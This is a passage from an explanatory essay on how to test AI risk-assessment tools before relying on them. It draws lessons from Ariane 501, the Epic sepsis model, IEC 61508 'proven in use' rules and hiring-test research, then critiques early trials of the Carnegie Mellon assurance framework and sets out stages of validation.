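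The engineers had tested the unit rigorously on its own, but never with Ariane 5's flight path. They had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but decided in 1992 to use software substitutes instead. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that separate tests or use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 data would have exposed the fault.

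The unit itself was flawed. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) quotes the conclusion that specification and design errors in the unit's software caused the loss. The faulty conversion was also present on Ariane 4, but those flights never triggered it. A good record can therefore mean that a component is sound, or that nobody has yet used it in the conditions that would break it. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists complete system tests with realistic data and as much real equipment as technically feasible.

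### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score used in hospitals, is closer to the scores in AI assessments. It estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The medical records company Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert setting studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it produced alerts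 for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

Much of the difference came from how success was defined, not just from the change of hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored scores that came after clinicians had already acted. He adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic's figure was evidence that the model could predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, but hospitals wanted warning of sepsis that clinicians hadn't yet noticed.

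Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version in which AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and let hospitals tune it with their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The first version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and the second from 0.82 to 0.92, so the weak results of 2021 do not apply to the current model.

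Each health system had tuned the model, but the right cut-off still varied a great deal. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's cut-off, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's.

The result also depended on how hospitals would use a score. At Emory, the AUC was 0.90 when the researchers judged each patient's stay as a whole, but 0.76 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed later in the stay. A nurse looking at a single score is closer to the second situation. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model locally.

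### How safety standards limit "proven in use" claims

Engineers who design safety systems for industrial plants are similarly tempted to reuse familiar components that were not developed to the relevant standard. IEC 61508, a widely used standard for electronic safety systems, lets them argue that such a component is "proven in use", but only if it meets strict requirements. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reprints an explanation of these requirements from the IEC, which publishes the standard. The component's earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If they differ in any way, the engineers must show, through analysis and tests, that hidden design faults are unlikely enough for the safety level they need. The failure data must be adequate, and the claimed failure rates must have a sufficient statistical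 basis.

Even a successful claim covers only the functions and interfaces that meet these requirements. Engineers must still calculate how often the hardware will fail at random and meet the rules on how the system responds to faults. They can reuse software with no operating history, but then they must rely on analysis and testing.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". The user needs records of hours in use and software versions, and a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. A supplier may carry out the assessment, but the user keeps overall responsibility for the safety system.

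*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) derives similar conditions from statistics. A component's past failure rate is a guide to its future one only if the component has been used in similar, representative conditions and its users have recorded every failure and all the time in use. After a bug fix, engineers usually have to treat the result as a different component.

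The amount of experience required is also large. For the lowest of the standard's four safety levels, Schäbe and Braband give a minimum of 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. That is long enough that a component that failed dangerously once every 100,000 hours on average, the worst rate that level allows, would have only about a 5% chance of reaching it without a dangerous failure. Ariane 4 flew 116 missions up to 2003, or about 116 hours if each lasted about an hour, as Schäbe and Braband assume.

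Their other example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that hospitals had accumulated about 50,000 hours of flawless operation before the first incident (the estimate seems to count each treatment as an hour). A hospital could truthfully have said that the machine had a clean record, but even the weakest safety claim would have required a record six times as long.

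AI risk tools would rarely meet these conditions. A rating scale fails dangerously when it gives a harmful system a low score, and nobody may ever connect the harm with the score. Designers also freely adjust the questions they borrow, which in Schäbe and Braband's terms would make those questions new components. The assessed systems change as well. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) warns that safety evidence can stop supporting a developer's claims when the design, operation or environment changes, and that developers traditionally look for these effects by hand.

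### When evidence has transferred

Demanding new evidence for every new setting can also be a mistake, as personnel psychologists learned from hiring tests. For more than 50 years, most of them believed that how well a test predicted job performance depended on the job and employer. They thought a test might work well at one firm and badly at a similar one, so each firm needed its own study.

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation was an illusion caused by small samples. If a test correlates at exactly 0.3 with performance at every firm, and each firm studies 50 workers, about 95% of the results will fall between 0.02 and 0.53. One firm could conclude that the test is useless and another that it is excellent, although it works equally well at both. Schmidt (1993) adds that researchers wrongly trusted significance tests to protect them from this problem.

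The remedy was validity generalisation, which combines many studies and corrects for sampling error and other distortions. It tests whether a measure predicts job performance regardless of the setting (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011). *Impact of Assessments of Validity Generalization and Situational Specificity* reports that such analyses found that standardised tests predicted performance better, and more consistently across jobs and organisations, than psychologists had believed. An employer could therefore make a reasonable forecast from published research, and that forecast might be more accurate than one based on a small study of its own.

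However, some of the estimates were too high. Employers see the job performance only of people they hire, who tend to have similar, high scores, and this makes the test look less predictive than it would be for all applicants. Analysts corrected for this, but *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that they had often corrected too much. It concludes that selection procedures are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than previously thought. A follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), describes many of the revised estimates as quite different from the earlier ones. AI risk scores have a similar problem, because the riskiest systems may never go into use.

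For AI risk assessment, this history suggests that a single poor local result shouldn't settle whether a tool works, because chance may explain why it does well in one small trial and badly in another. But psychologists could generalise because they had many studies that compared similar tests with the same kind of outcome. Most components of AI risk tools have been tested in only one or two studies, which usually measure agreement between assessors rather than harm.

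Reusing a component also helps when there is little research on it, because people have already tried to answer its questions and found some of the confusing ones. For example, a designer who borrows CVSS knows from Wunder and colleagues' study which questions need more guidance. A new component may have just as many faults, but nobody knows what they are.

Evidence of failure often transfers better than evidence of success. If trained raters could not agree on the answer to a question, busy officials are unlikely to agree either unless the designer fixes the question.

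It is reasonable to rely on earlier evidence about a component when:

- the designer has kept its wording, order, answer options and scoring;
- the new assessors have similar knowledge and training, and work from similar files;
- the new systems resemble those in the earlier studies, including the difficult cases;
- the result has the same meaning and informs the same kind of decision;
- several reasonably large studies point the same way;
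- no other part of the tool changes what goes into the component or distorts what comes out.

If the city's trained security staff scored AI agents using the original AIVSS questions, the city could reasonably expect their severity bands to match about as often as in Aviv and colleagues' study, allowing for the small number of raters. It would still have no evidence about the levels it calculated from those scores.

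When only some of the conditions hold, the evidence may still count in part. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows how to calculate how much it should count for a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. In the paper's example, the assessors are 80% confident beforehand that the car fails in no more than one in 10,000 driving scenarios in either season. They are also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The method gives the least favourable result across all sets of prior beliefs that fit these statements.

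After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessors can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to about 89.9%, roughly as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would. Further winter scenarios add less and less.

These inputs are illustrative. Under this method, assessors can count the winter driving only because they have a reason to think that summer is no worse. The city would need a similar reason to think that its setting is no harder for the borrowed parts than the original one. It has reason to believe that its setting is harder, because it has untrained officials instead of practised raters and a vendor's brochure instead of a specified design.

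## Testing a new tool before it is used

A designer who assembles a tool from existing parts therefore has to test the whole tool. Most designers publish no such tests, but a team at Carnegie Mellon University has described its early tests in detail. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents the team's procedure for outsiders to assess an AI system. The team calls this assurance, a term from accounting, because the assessor examines how the system was built as well as how it performs, can start before anyone uses the system, and recommends improvements.

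### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim and colleagues took much of their framework from existing sources. Its six roles, which range from an organisation's leaders to the communities a system affects, come from NIST's framework and Kuehnert and colleagues' review of tools. Kim and colleagues also drew on NIST's framework to choose the stages of a system's life, from deciding whether to build it to monitoring it in use. The responsibility matrix, a grid showing who does what at each stage, is standard in project management. They publish it blank because responsibilities depend on the system. Many organisations already use maturity matrices, which describe levels of practice from poor to excellent. The language of the final grades comes from financial auditing.

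The new parts are the interview questions for each role, the descriptions of each level of practice, and the rules for the final grade. An assessor interviews people in every role and collects the system's data, code and documents. The assessor then gives each of 41 subcategories two ratings, one for process and one for outcomes. Each rating is Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. For example, the process for monitoring is Lagging if the team has not thought about how to monitor the system, and the outcome is Lagging if no monitoring is in place.

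These 82 ratings determine a grade from 1 to 4:

- Grade 1 means that the assessor didn't have enough access to rate everything.
- Grade 2 means that at least one rating is Lagging.
- Grade 3 means that the lowest rating is Basic.
- Grade 4 means that every rating is Intermediate or better.

Under these rules, excellent documentation can't make up for missing monitoring, whereas it could if the assessor added up points. But a system with one Lagging practice gets the same grade as a system with 82, and a single mistaken rating can decide the result. Suppose a system has no Lagging practices, but the assessor has a 1% chance of wrongly rating each of the 82 practices as Lagging. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^82, or about 56%, so the system would get grade 2 more often than not.

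### What the early tests found

Two of the researchers tried the framework on two real systems, in interviews of one to two hours each. They interviewed four employees of a large private company about a document-tagging system it had already withdrawn. They also interviewed seven people about a system, then still in testing, that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance.

The interviews revealed plausible problems. The company had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. One employee described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Both projects had lost knowledge when staff left.

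It's hard to tell how much the framework contributed to these findings. The interviews about the tagging tool helped the researchers design the maturity matrix, so it isn't surprising that the matrix fitted that system. The employees also knew that the project had failed, which makes its early mistakes easier to see. And nobody checked whether an experienced auditor without the framework would have found the same problems.

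The trials also left out half of the ratings. Kim and colleagues did not collect the data, performance records or documentation that an assessor needs to judge outcomes. Under the framework's rules, an assessor who couldn't get this material would have to give grade 1. Kim and colleagues also did not interview anyone from the communities the systems affected, and they don't report having two assessors rate the same system independently.

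Six experts in AI auditing, assurance or governance then watched a roughly ten-minute presentation and gave their opinions. Most found the framework comprehensive and expected professionals to learn it easily. But none had used it, and the researchers had recruited them through professional contacts and referrals. Three thought assessors' skills or inconsistent judgements could lead to errors, which one said could be "quite severe". One found the framework too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car manufacturer couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment.

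Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They say a true test of effectiveness would be a "randomized longitudinal study", in which assessors diagnose a system's problems, help the organisation fix them, and return over time to see whether the system has improved more than it would have under another approach. Yet they also write that finding problems "demonstrates [the framework's] effectiveness at diagnosing issues". By their own definition, effectiveness requires a causal link between using the framework and the result, and their two trials can't establish one because they had no comparison. NIST and PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, helped fund the work, which is another reason for outsiders to repeat the tests.

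### A rights assessment linked to measurements

In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, De Santis and Esposito combine the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act with ISO/IEC 42005 and attach a measurement to each requirement. For human oversight, they measure the median time clinicians take to respond after a recommendation appears on their screen. An assessor can't inflate this figure as easily as a written answer about "adequate oversight". But a short delay could also mean that clinicians approve recommendations without reading them.

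De Santis and Esposito tried the method on one clinical decision-support system, simulating heavy workloads and missing data. Clinicians responded too slowly under heavy load, and the system's explanations were incomplete for unusual recommendations. They conclude that the method "proves effective", but a single case without a comparison can't show that. They had planned but not yet held consultations with vulnerable communities and with legal or human rights experts. The paper also describes the system inconsistently, since the main text says it helps with emergency triage and deteriorating patients, while the appendix says it predicts diabetes in healthy people.

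An expert on ISO/IEC 42005 would probably also have noticed that De Santis and Esposito link the rights assessment to clauses that don't match the standard. They cite clauses on context (clause 4), operation (8) and improvement (10). In the standard itself, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), clause 4 lists abbreviations and clause 6 is the last. The numbers match ISO/IEC 42001 instead, whose contents appear in Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024). A company that followed the mapping could cover parts of ISO/IEC 42001 and think it had covered ISO/IEC 42005.

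### The stages of testing

Both tools had early trials, but a new tool needs several kinds of test, each of which supports a different claim.

| Stage | Who takes part | What a good result allows the designer to claim |
|---|---|---|
| Review of coverage | Experts who did not design the tool | These experts found no important gaps |
| Trial interviews on wording | Intended assessors | Assessors understand the questions as intended |
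| Pilots | Intended assessors working on real systems | Assessors can complete the tool with the time and files they have |
| Agreement study | Several assessors who rate the same systems separately | The result depends little on who the assessor is |
| Comparison with a criterion | Investigators who have not seen the scores | Systems with higher scores have more faults or cause more harm |
| Trial of effect on decisions | Similar teams working with and without the tool | Using the tool improves decisions |
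| Monitoring after release | Everyone who uses the tool | The tool still works as systems and users change |

The tests that take the least effort come first because they can save the effort of running later ones. For example, measuring whether assessors agree on a question is pointless if they don't understand it. A designer who changes the tool after a later test may also have to repeat some of the earlier ones.

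Experts reviewing the tool's coverage should list what it ought to cover before they see it, because a finished questionnaire can limit what they think of. The designer can also test the reviewers by removing a few important questions and counting how many reviewers notice. Ratings of a finished product are weaker evidence. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), practitioners and compliance experts rated a new template as broader and more complete than an existing one. This is evidence that the template seemed more complete to them, but not that its users would find more risks.

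In a trial interview, an intended assessor explains each question in their own words and answers it for a system they know. The designer then rewrites any confusing questions and tries them on new people. In the Carnegie Mellon trials, one user of the housing system found the questions so far from their usual way of thinking that they didn't know whether their answers had helped, and they doubted that people who needed housing would understand the questions at all.

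### How little a few pilots prove

Pilots can show that a tool takes too long or asks for files that nobody has. They are much worse at showing that it rarely misses anything. Suppose assessors try a tool on several systems that each have a serious problem, and they find the problem every time. The miss rate is the share of such systems on which the tool would fail to reveal the problem. With 95% confidence, the highest miss rate compatible with *n* perfect trials is:

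highest miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a miss | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A tool that misses 78% of serious problems would still find the problem in both of two pilots about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22). Two perfect pilots therefore can't rule out a tool that misses most serious problems. Thirty perfect pilots would be fairly good evidence that a tool finds most of them, though a tool that misses one in ten could still get that result.

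The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. The document-tagging system helped to shape the Carnegie Mellon matrix, so at most one of that framework's two trials counts, and the limit rises to 95%. Even that limit assumes that the remaining trial succeeded. To check this, a separate team would need to search the system thoroughly for problems the assessors should have found. No such team took part in the Carnegie Mellon trials, so nobody knows how many problems the interviews missed.

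### Tests of agreement and accuracy

In an agreement study, people who did not design the tool rate the same systems from the same files without discussing them. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of the VERA-MH rubric, is a good model. Three clinicians each rated 90 conversations on five dimensions, for a total of 1,350 ratings. The most common rating made up only 33.6% of the total, and two clinicians choosing at random with the same rating frequencies would have matched only about 28% of the time, so the clinicians had plenty of room to disagree. The researchers also excluded one clinician when analyzing how realistic the simulated users were, because that clinician had helped create them.

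The designer should calculate agreement before the assessors settle their differences. Huang and colleagues compared two assessors' scores, then resolved the ambiguous cases by choosing the lower score. Agreement can be worse than chance, as it was for proper boundaries in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203). In that case, the designer should decide which standard applies before giving the assessors more practice.

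Assessors can also agree because the same irrelevant feature influences all of them. Tempest-Walters tested whether length affected scores by writing longer and shorter versions of each rheumatology treatment plan with the same clinical content. The city could describe one AI system in both a polished brochure and plain notes, then give each version to a different group of assessors. A large difference in scores would suggest that the tool partly measures presentation.

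To test a tool's accuracy, the designer needs to compare its results with evidence gathered independently of the tool. Records of actual harm are the most relevant evidence but can take years to collect. A separate team can produce a list of faults more quickly. The designer can also plant known faults in a test copy of a system and count how many the assessors find, although this only tests for faults the designer thought of.

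In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) tested a tool that recommends past AI incidents relevant to a new product. They trained it on products and incidents from May 2023 to October 2024, then tried it on products from the next 20 months. Its recommendations beat those of a simpler system in 85.3% of comparisons, almost as often as on the original data (86.2%).

This is useful evidence that the tool did not quickly become outdated, but the criterion was weak. A language model judged which recommendations were more relevant, people checked only a sample, and the training data also consisted of a language model's ratings. Tang and colleagues later added 13 features based on feedback from a study with 21 users, and the tool then won 91.4% of comparisons. But the same study also shaped the new judging criteria, so some of the increase may come from the change in criteria. A better criterion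 would be whether the new products later failed in ways that resembled the recommended incidents.

### Tests of effect on decisions

People can be wrong about whether a tool helped them, so asking them is not enough. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 software developers. The developers estimated afterwards that AI had reduced their working time by 20%, but it had increased their working time by 19%. AI tools are much better now, so the slowdown is poor evidence about current ones. But the developers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done the work, and users of a risk assessment could make the same mistake.

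Preferences have a similar weakness. In *RiskRAG* (2025), 74% of participants preferred a new kind of risk report to an existing model card. The new report may be better, but this result doesn't show that participants would make better decisions with it.

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring a decision by asking 235 people to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system, using either a short card or a full impact assessment report. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is good evidence that the card helped with the task, but a well-written email can still recommend the wrong decision, and no real system depended on these emails.

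The city could randomly choose which of its AI projects use a new tool, then have a separate team record whether each project's serious faults were fixed before launch. But officials may apply what they learn from the tool to projects that don't use it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Berman and colleagues describe a similar problem in education, where students move between the classes that a study is comparing. Assigning whole departments instead of projects would reduce the problem. If the city can't assign departments randomly, it can compare the change in results in departments that adopt the tool with the change over the same period in departments that don't.

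Such a trial needs many projects. Suppose half of projects fix their serious faults without the tool and three quarters do with it, which would be a large effect. The trial would need about 58 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if the city assigned whole departments, rather than individual projects, to each group. Few cities start 116 AI projects in a year, so several cities would have to run the trial together.

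A successful trial covers only the version that people tested. RiskLens adds new products and incidents every month without retraining its model, so the same product could get different recommendations in June than in January. Designers can check for such changes by reassessing a fixed set of example systems after every update. If the results change, designers should find out why before users rely on the new version.

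### When AI changes faster than the studies

Kim and colleagues expect thorough tests of usability and effectiveness to take several years. By then, the AI systems in the study may be obsolete and the tool itself may have changed. This is a serious objection to requiring a long trial before any new tool is used. But rapid change doesn't make an untested tool more trustworthy, because it also makes it harder for the designer to know whether the tool works.

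Trials are also possible when conditions keep changing. Berman and colleagues point out that education researchers run studies despite new policies, school closures and teachers' strikes. A designer can keep one version of a tool unchanged for the length of a study while developing the next. After the study, the parts that depend most on what AI can do, such as a list of possible attacks, will need retesting more often than a question about who handles complaints.

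Most stages also take much less than several years. A designer can probably complete the expert review and trial interviews in a few weeks. An agreement study can start as soon as there are assessors and files. Huang and colleagues used frozen copies of two software projects, so both assessors saw the same evidence even if the projects later changed.

Past cases can provide a quick test of a tool's accuracy. Assessors would use the tool to rate some systems that later had serious problems and some that apparently did not, working only from files that existed before launch. Whoever designs the test would have to remove names and other clues so that assessors didn't recognise a famous failure. This test can't show how the tool will handle a new kind of AI, but a tool that can't separate past failures from successes is unlikely to do better on future systems.

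The city can also study the tool's effects while introducing it. If it can train only a few departments at a time, it can choose their order at random and use the departments still waiting as a comparison group. Within months, it could see whether departments with the tool fix more faults before launch, but it would take longer to see whether residents suffer less harm.

### What an untested tool can be used for

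An untested tool can still be useful if a wrong answer would do little damage. A team can use the tool's questions as a meeting agenda, use its risk list to prompt ideas before a hazard analysis, or use it to decide which documents to request from a vendor. The city could also score all its projects and withhold the scores from the people making decisions. That would provide data for later validation without letting the scores influence the outcomes.

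The label for a new tool should state what testing the tool has had and what its users should not do with it. For example, it might read, "Experts have reviewed the questions, and assessors have tried them on two systems. Nobody has tested whether assessors agree or whether scores predict harm. Do not use the score to approve, reject or rank systems." The label should appear on every report that contains a score, since managers may never see the manual.

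Even limited use has drawbacks. The interviews take staff time, and Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will use assessments to appear responsible without changing anything. A vendor could advertise a grade of 4 from the Carnegie Mellon framework before anyone knows whether another assessor would have given a similar grade.

Limited use of an untested tool is safest when the tool can add scrutiny but not remove it. If an untested questionnaire leads a city to discover that nobody monitors its housing model, officials can confirm the problem and fix it even if the questionnaire is invalid. If the questionnaire reveals no problems, officials have learned very little and should keep every safeguard they would otherwise have used.
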